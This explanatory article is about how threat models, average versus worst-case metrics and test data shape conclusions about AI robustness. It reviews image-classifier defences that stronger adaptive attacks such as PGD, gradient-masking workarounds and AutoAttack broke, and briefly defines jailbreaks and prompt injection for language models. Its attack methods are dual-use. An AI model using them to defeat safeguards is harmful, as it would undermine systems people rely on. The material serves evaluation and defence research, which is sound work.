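# How the choice of threat model, average or worst case, and test data changes conclusions about AI robustness

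## What a robustness result measures

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change. The change may be accidental, as when rain on a lens blurs a photograph, or deliberate, as when a spammer respells a word to get past a filter. Researchers measure robustness by running a model on changed inputs and counting how often it still gives an acceptable answer. That count depends heavily on how they set up the test, so two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

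An imaginary image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list ("bus", "cat" and so on), labels 95% of ordinary test images correctly. When an evaluator adds random noise that shifts each pixel by at most a small amount, accuracy falls to 90%. When the evaluator instead searches for the most damaging shift within the same limit for each image, accuracy falls to 5%. The 95% is a baseline, since those images are unaltered. A fair measure of the classifier's robustness is 90% for someone whose camera has a noisy sensor, and 5% for someone whose opponents can edit the image files. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues more generally that a model, an instrument and a protocol together produce a benchmark result at a particular time, so the result is not an intrinsic property of the model.

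### Four choices behind one number

Anyone who computes a robustness score has to choose the starting inputs, the allowed changes (or the attacker), what counts as a failure, and how to combine the outcomes into one number.

The starting inputs come from a distribution, which is a population of possible inputs together with how often each kind occurs. Daytime photographs of a city's roads are one distribution, and night-time photographs of the same roads are another. The perturbation set is all the changed versions of an input that the evaluation permits, such as every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. To combine outcomes, an evaluator can take the mean over random changes, look only at the worst outcome for each input, or look at the tail, such as the worst 1% of outcomes. In the imaginary case, this choice accounts for the whole difference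 between 90% and 5%, because the images, the size limit and the definition of an error stay the same.

Even for classifiers, researchers define failure in different ways. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers often count a failure only where the model had labelled the original input correctly, while some count any change that alters the model's label. How failures are counted can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 unmodified images correctly, and still labels 30 of those 60 correctly under attack. Its error rate under attack is 70% over all the images, while the attack's success rate is 50% over the images the classifier originally labelled correctly.

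### Average case and worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, write the two standard quantities side by side. Let *h* be the classifier, *x* an input with correct answer *y*, *δ* a change to that input, and *ℓ* the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. *D* is the distribution of inputs. For the average-case loss, the evaluator draws changes at random from a stated distribution *P(x)*:

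$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P(x)}\big[\,\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]\Big]$$

For the worst-case loss, the evaluator takes the most damaging change in the perturbation set *Δ(x)*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With this loss, each formula gives an error rate, and one minus the error rate is the accuracy. For the second formula, this is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change.

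A classifier can have 90% accuracy under random noise and 5% robust accuracy on the same images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, it gets 5 wrong whatever the noise, 5 right under every allowed change, and the other 90 right except under certain changes. If its average error under noise is 10%, those 90 fragile images contribute 5 percentage points, so the classifier gets each of them wrong in about one of every eighteen noise draws. Robust accuracy counts an image as wrong if any allowed change causes an error, however rarely that change comes up in random noise. If the harmful changes came up once in a billion draws, accuracy under noise would rise to about 95%, but robust accuracy would still be 5%.

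Random testing is unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, an evaluator who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. A search designed to find failures may find one quickly. They therefore recommend worst-case analysis even to people who aren't concerned about attackers, because if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, it probably won't misbehave by chance either. Rice and colleagues report the usual complaints that worst-case measures focus too much on the worst case and that average-case measures are not robust enough. They propose a scale of measures running from one to the other.

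The term "worst case" is slightly misleading because the evaluator finds the most damaging change for each input and then averages the results over inputs. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy could be perfect on nine of ten equally common classes and fail completely on the tenth, which would be dangerous if the tenth were pedestrians. Scoring the classifier by its worst input instead would help little, because any classifier with a single mistake would score zero.

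The mean is also easier to compute than the maximum. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a decent estimate of the mean. Finding the maximum would require an evaluator to account for every allowed change, which is usually intractable, so evaluators use an attack (a search procedure for damaging changes) instead. If the attack finds a failure, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, either no damaging change exists or the search missed it. The reported robust accuracy on a given set of test images is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The imaginary classifier's reported 5% means that its true robust accuracy on those images is between 0% and 5%.

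Carlini and colleagues also describe a measure with no fixed limit on how much an input can be changed. For each input, the evaluator looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail, then reports the mean or median size of those changes.

### Threat models and access

A perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may change anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's answer is then little evidence of whether it is robust.

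Some attackers are content with any error, while others need a particular one. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to pass it as harmless and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program. The changes an attacker may make also depend on the task. For images, researchers commonly cap the distance between the original and the changed version, for example by forbidding a shift of more than *ε* in any pixel, and assume that such small changes don't alter the true class. Malware may change a great deal as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the distance caps used for images are highly limited and match real threats imperfectly. They defend them as a well-defined exercise and add that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. A model that succeeds under them may still fail under those more realistic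 threats.

The standard vocabulary for describing an attacker's knowledge comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its insides and can only query it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box access comes in two forms, one of which gives the attacker more information than the other.

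| Access | What the attacker has with an image classifier | What the attacker has with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, parameters and any defence | The same, including the model's weights |
| Black-box with scores | The confidence for each class | The generated text plus the probabilities behind it |
| Black-box with outputs only | The final label | The generated text |

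White-box tests are more demanding than black-box tests, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within it, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The argument for black-box tests is that they are more realistic, since most outsiders who attack a commercial system have only the interface that ordinary customers use.

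A threat model also includes the attacker's budget. In research on images, "perturbation budget" usually means the size limit *ε*, but an attacker also uses queries, computing time and attempts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort alongside knowledge and constraints because including it brings a threat model closer to the attacks that people could really mount. An attacker with ten queries poses a different threat from one with ten million, even if both see only final labels.

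A threat model also limits which attacks can refute a robustness claim. If researchers claim that a defence is robust to changes up to a certain size, a critic who breaks it with larger changes has not refuted that claim, but has learned something about how useful the defence is in practice.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the change to a picture is too faint for a person to notice. Language models face further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Vassilev and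 colleagues call this "indirect prompt injection" and use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

The same four choices apply to language models, with some changes of name. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the input distribution becomes a distribution over harmful goals, and the perturbation set becomes the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of goals for which an attack succeeded, and it depends on whether the attacker gets one attempt per goal or the best of many. The failure rule becomes much harder to apply. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but deciding whether a long reply really helps with a forbidden request takes a judge, which may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another model. Chouldechova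 and colleagues stress that the judge only approximates, often very imperfectly, the definition of success that the evaluator cares about.

### Distribution shift and contamination

Test data can make a robustness result misleading even when the attacker, the combining rule and the failure rule are well chosen. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model later receives, such as data from another season, another hospital's scanners or users who write in slang. Training-data contamination occurs when the training data includes test items, or material similar enough to them to raise the score.

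Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify treating the error on a test set as an estimate of the error on new data. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Contamination breaks the first condition, so the score is no longer a sound estimate even for new data of the same kind. Distribution shift need not break any of them, because the score may still be a good estimate for data like the test data. The mistake is to apply that score to a different kind of data, which requires a separate inference that Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation.

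In a hypothetical example, a model would get 80% on new photographs like those in its test and 60% on photographs from its users' phones. An uncontaminated test gives about 80%, which is correct for test-like photographs but 20 points too high for phone photographs. If the test photographs leak into the training data and the score rises to 88%, it is 8 points too high for test-like photographs and 28 points too high for phone photographs. Contamination, as defined here, raises the score, while shift can make the score too high or too low for the users' photographs, which might have been easier than the test.

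Adding more test items of the same kind would fix neither contamination nor shift. The main remedy for contamination is to keep test data secret. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that training on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, may raise a system's score above what it would get on unseen data, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment. Secrecy does not help with shift, which requires the evaluator to make the test resemble the conditions of use, or to collect data from those conditions and measure again.

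### Estimates and estimands

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from the estimand, the quantity that number is meant to approximate. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, observes that a single set of test runs can support several scores with different estimands, depending on the population of tasks, the source of the success labels and the resources the rules allow. Even accuracy can have more than one estimand. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates may coincide, but the second is more uncertain because it also reflects chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*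 (2026) also distinguishes performance on the benchmark's own distribution from performance on an idealised distribution with as little contamination as possible.

Suppose the imaginary classifier was tested on 1,000 images. Sampling error on each of its three scores would then be a percentage point or two either way, far too little to explain a gap between 90% and 5%. Those two scores estimate different things, and a larger test would only make each estimate more precise.

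Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Readers have to infer whether that difference holds for patients outside the trial, and judge whether survival is the right measure of a better treatment, since side effects and cost also matter. But if the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients had enrolled. Comparing one classifier's accuracy under random noise with another's accuracy under changes chosen to cause errors is the same kind of mistake.

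## Image-classifier defences that were tested with weak attacks

From about 2017 to 2020, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples in images. Designers often reported high robust accuracy, which other researchers soon reduced to almost zero with stronger attacks. These attacks used the perturbation set that each defence's designers had chosen but searched it more effectively.

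Most of these tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Attackers could usually change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of the unmodified photographs correctly, but almost none after a competent attack within that limit.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if each colour value in the picture rose slightly. In training, developers use gradients to adjust the model's parameters and lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to raise it:

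1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value one small step up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the rule for one round, which for this kind of limit is

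$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big)$$

Here *B* is the set of allowed pictures around the original, *α* is the step size and *L* is the loss. With a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale and steps of 2, a colour value that began at 100 and has reached 107 would move to 109, and the projection would return it to 108.

PGD is a local search, so it can stop too early. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a defence that trained several networks together and rewarded them for scoring the wrong classes differently. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), using attacks with only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different attack, which starts from a badly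 distorted picture that the model gets wrong and works back towards the original. After a few repeats, accuracy was 0%.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can also defeat PGD by making the gradient useless. If the loss rises in steps, like a terraced hillside, it is flat almost everywhere and PGD has no slope to follow. There may be as many damaging changes as before, but PGD cannot find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and describe three causes.

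Some defences include a step that gives the attacker no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code for 0.67 is the same, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the picture through the real defence, but use a smooth approximation of the encoding when they compute the gradient. Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing every picture by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over many draws. A third group passes the picture through a long repeated computation that makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. An approximation often works against these defences too.

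The scale of a network's outputs can hide the gradient. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant doesn't change the predicted labels, but it can make cross-entropy, the usual training loss, so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a model that labelled 81% of unmodified pictures correctly. The model's accuracy was 80% under a cross-entropy attack, but only 41% under a similar attack whose loss does not depend on scale.

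A defence's own published results often contain signs that the attack was too weak, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or an attack with no limit sometimes failing. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy in its published tests at a perturbation limit of 0.5, and its designers took the results as evidence of robustness. But that limit lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so the classifier must give every picture the same answer, which is right about one time in ten. True robust accuracy therefore could not have been much above 10%, and the attack used in the tests must have failed on many pictures where a stronger one would have succeeded.

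### What remained of the published results

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were presented as having white-box robustness, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. They found that designers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack.

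| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Limit | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture first) | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its largest signals) with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
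| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the picture with others) on a robust base model | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The mixup defence's score did not collapse, but the base model scored 42.5% without the defence. The defence's apparent gain of about 14 points shrank to between one and two points.

Some designers had given reasons for not running a stronger attack. The team behind random resizing wrote that an attack over many more random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another team, whose defence rebuilt pictures from patches of clean ones, credited its success partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues accept that this defence may be stronger against someone who doesn't know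 exactly how it picks the patches, but such an attacker is weaker than the white-box one they were testing. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original tests of the thirteen defences did not establish the value of the ideas behind them, not that those ideas are worthless. Twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### Why adversarial training held up

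Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, survived. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked pictures. Formally, the developer chooses the parameters *θ* to minimise the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum. Training with it adds no step function, randomness or loop to the finished classifier, so an attacker can still use the classifier's gradients, but they lead to fewer errors. The method's designers had also checked for hidden gradients and made a modest claim. Athalye and colleagues could not get accuracy below 47% at the 0.031 limit, and two years later Croce and Hein's stronger attacks lowered it only to 44%.

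Adding a gradient-hiding component to adversarial training can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, well below adversarial training alone. If the component weakens the attack used in training, the model is not trained on the hardest images and does not learn to resist them.

Adversarial training still had no clear successor in 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but says it is hard to scale to large models, reduces accuracy on unmodified pictures, and is unreliable against kinds of change not included in training.

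### Combining attacks picture by picture

An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine the results for each picture before averaging. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly under attack A and 58 under attack B. It would be natural to report the lower figure, 58%. But the two attacks may succeed on different pictures:

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
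| Correct under A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong under A | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

An attacker who can try both attacks fails only on the 40 pictures that survive both, so the evaluator should report 40%. Averaging the two scores would give 59%, which is even further off than the lower score of 58%. The evaluator cannot calculate the 40% from the two scores alone, because totals of 60 and 58 allow an overlap of anywhere from 18 to 58 pictures. In practice the overlap is often large. For a k-winners-take-all model, Croce and Hein measured 32.3% accuracy under one attack, 20.4% under another and 18.5% under all four of their attacks combined.

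Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning by the user. Each later attack tries only the pictures that have survived so far:

- A version of PGD with cross-entropy loss starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- A second version aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the correct class's lead over a rival by a gap between other scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect.
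- The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, so hidden gradients do not stop it.

Testing with several attacks matters because any one attack can fail badly. One model scored 89% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under another. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference for the other was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

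### Upper and lower bounds

Even a good set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular picture alters its label. If the attacks leave 60 of 100 pictures correctly labelled, and an evaluator can certify the correct label for 35 of those, robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. The other 25 of those 60 are undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that a damaging change exists.

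The bounds from attacks and certificates are sometimes close. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to be easy to certify. Its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, and the certificates guaranteed 93.32%, so its true worst-case accuracy on that test set lies within a range of 0.64 points. Such tight results are unusual. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certificates from randomised smoothing, a common method that averages a model's answers over random noise, typically cover only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

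### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the evaluation themselves at fixed perturbation limits, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They report only upper bounds on robustness, because certified lower bounds often greatly understate it.

The leaderboard does not accept classifiers that have generally zero gradients, use randomness when they label a picture, or run an optimisation loop for each picture. These rules exclude thermometer encoding and random resizing, among others, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it fails. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a reliable test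 appears.

The leaderboard seems to have grown little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws models from it, counts 98 for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, all published between 2018 and 2024. A March 2026 snapshot in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes a 2021 model with 66.1% robust accuracy and 88.7% accuracy on unmodified pictures. Its robust accuracy is 22 points higher than that of the original adversarially trained model under the same attacks, so defences have improved, but it still misclassifies at least a third of the pictures under attack. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the one that researchers widely consider most reliable.

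Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) consider it arbitrary to rank models at a single limit on the size of the change to an image. In *ROBIC*, they instead measure how large a change must be to halve a model's accuracy. They report white-box and black-box results separately, and among 16 models for larger photographs, they found that doing well against one type of attack did not imply doing well against the other.

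### When the standard test becomes a target

Once every paper reports the same test, designers can tune their defences to it, knowingly or not. A high AutoAttack score might then mean only that a defence resists AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a "minimal test". Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

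AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one model with the k-winners-take-all defence to 18.5%, compared with the roughly 50% its designers had claimed. Croce and colleagues noticed that the black-box attack had done much better than the white-box ones, a sign of hidden gradients. They reran the black-box attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack around the defence's weakness and reduced the accuracy of a different network that used it to 0.16%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the defence was weak, but it still overestimated its robustness.

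RobustBench therefore flags results that look unreliable, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Some of the checking can be automatic. *Auto-ART* reports that one test for hidden gradients caught 11 of 12 known cases. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks with one assembled by a program, though designers could eventually tune their defences to that as well. A fixed suite is still useful for rejecting bad defences and comparing similar ones. But a good score is weak evidence that a defence with an unusual mechanism is robust until somebody has tried to break that mechanism specifically.

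### Planted training examples

Even when the attack is strong, the test result is an average, which can hide how fragile the weakest cases are. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed an audit that looks for such cases. The audit uses canaries, an idea borrowed from privacy research. A canary is an example that an auditor plants in the training data.

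Jung and Szyller used a separate model to pick 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures that seemed to lie near a boundary between classes. They replaced each picture's label with that model's second choice, so a cat might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new model with the defence, kept the relabelled pictures for which it had learned the false label, and used PGD to search for a small change to each picture that would make the model predict the true label.

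With Madry-type adversarial training, the model learned 67% of the false labels. PGD, within the usual 8/255 limit, reversed 91% of those, but the ordinary attack success rate on test pictures was only 37%. Robust accuracy was 51%, close to the 49% of a model trained without canaries, so the standard score did not reveal this difference.

The 91% and the 37% measure different things, however. An ordinary attack pushes a correctly labelled picture into a wrong class, whereas the audit pushes a mislabelled picture back into its true class. In a control experiment, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an untouched training picture of the same class that seemed about as close to a boundary. The model gave the second-choice label to 24% of these pictures, and PGD restored the true label for 99% of that group, with smaller changes on average than the canaries had needed. Mislabelled pictures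 near a boundary are therefore easy to reverse, whether or not anyone planted them. Jung and Szyller reply that planting makes this fragile state common enough to study.

The audit also found a difference between two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, that score similarly on the standard measure. Their robust accuracies were 53% and 50%, but their reversal rates were 89% and 64%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because each rate covers only the false labels that the model learned, and MART learned 81% of them while TRADES learned 98%.

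Results for certified defences are easier to interpret. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius (the largest change the proof covers) was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. The PGD attack did not change any canary's label within its certified radius.

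## Classifiers robust to one kind of change and not to another

Even a perfect search of one set of perturbations may reveal little about a classifier's robustness to another. Some classifiers really do resist one kind of small change but fail under another that a person would find no more disruptive.

### The geometry of norm balls

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. To measure the size of a change *δ*, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns the 3,072 separate changes into one number. Three norms are common:

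$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. A norm ball is the set of pictures within a given distance of the original. The table shows how far an attacker can move the colour values, on the 0–255 scale, under three typical limits.

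| Limit | One value alone | All 3,072 values together |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 |
| L1 of 2000/255 | 255 (the whole range) | 0.65 |

Moving every value by 8 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the L2 limit. But the L2 limit lets a single value move about 16 times as far as the L∞ limit does, so neither ball contains the other. An L∞ ball would need a limit of 0.5 to contain the L2 ball, and that is enough to turn any picture completely grey.

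### Training on one change and testing on another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, against L1 changes of up to 2000/255, or against both. For the combined version, they attacked each training picture in both ways and trained on whichever result was worse for the model. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test pictures:

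| Training | Unmodified | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Attacker picks either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The L∞ model's 71.0% accuracy is a sound result for the L∞ ball, but its accuracy in the L1 ball is only 16.4%. Training on both attacks helps a great deal. A model that matched each single-attack model on its own attack could score up to 66.2% in the last column. The model trained on both scores 61.1%, and the five-point gap is not much more than the sampling error on 1,000 pictures.

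The L∞ model did even worse, with 8.7% accuracy, when the attacker could choose between L∞ noise and a small rotation or shift of the picture. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker blend the two, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. Accuracy fell to 56.0%, so robustness to each change separately does not guarantee robustness to a mixture.

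### Why one model may not resist both

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for one artificial task, no training method could avoid a trade-off. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, each equal to 0.054 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. One weak feature alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

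An L∞ attacker who may move every value by 0.108 can make all the weak features lean the wrong way, while leaving the strong one intact. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can't shift all the weak ones, which would take a budget of about 333. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1 could therefore be a positive example after the L∞ attack or a negative example after the L1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. Whichever label the classifier gives, it is wrong in one of the cases. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%, so on average it does no better than random guessing.

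Tramèr and Boneh note that this task is much simpler than real data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of the model trained on both attacks add up to 128%, so the conflict there is far milder.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, hidden gradients made one model look more robust than it was. The model, trained on L∞ changes of up to 0.3, scored 78.1% under an L2 version of PGD, better than the 74.7% of a model trained on L2 changes. An attack that uses no gradients cut the first model's score to 14.0%. Its first layer had learned to ignore most signals below 0.3. Because nearly all pixels in a digit picture are black, this left PGD with no gradient to follow, even though an L2 attacker can change a few pixels by well over 0.3. A model trained on all three norms reached only 52.4% when the attacker could pick any of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation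 Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) found the same gradient masking, and also found that most earlier methods resisted only two of the three norms at a time on MNIST.

Some researchers had described the L∞ model's weakness as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh consider that somewhat unfair, because the model does exactly what its designers trained it to do.

### Changes that nobody trained for

Designers cannot train against an attack they have not thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests models on six attacks kept out of training, including optimised fog and snow, warping, and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file. The photographs come from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A score of 100 means a model does as well against an attack as the best models trained on that attack. The score covers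 six sizes of each attack, because a model that seemed to resist slight warping failed when the warping was stronger.

When Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit used in training from 8 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, the L∞ score rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score on the six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8. Anyone who compared the two models only by L∞ score would have picked the one that did worse against unforeseen attacks. Accuracy on unmodified pictures also fell, from 79.8% to 70.8%, but that cannot fully explain the lower average, because a model trained on large L2 changes had 68.3% accuracy on unmodified pictures and still averaged 50.5 on the six attacks. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

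In the 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested models for all 1,000 ImageNet classes against eight attacks. The last column below gives each model's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Model | Unmodified | L∞ attack (4/255) | Mean of eight other attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
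| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 (large-scale pretraining) | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The L∞-trained ResNet-50 scores 39 points higher than ConvNeXt-V2-large under the L∞ attack but 9 points lower on the mean of the other attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a newer and larger network, so the lower mean does not show that L∞ training is harmful. L∞ training raised ResNet-50's own mean on those other attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are correlated but distinct.

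They also recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training. But for the two ResNet-50 models in the table, the advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2 model scores 39.7% and the L∞ model 6.9%. Without that attack, their means would be 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

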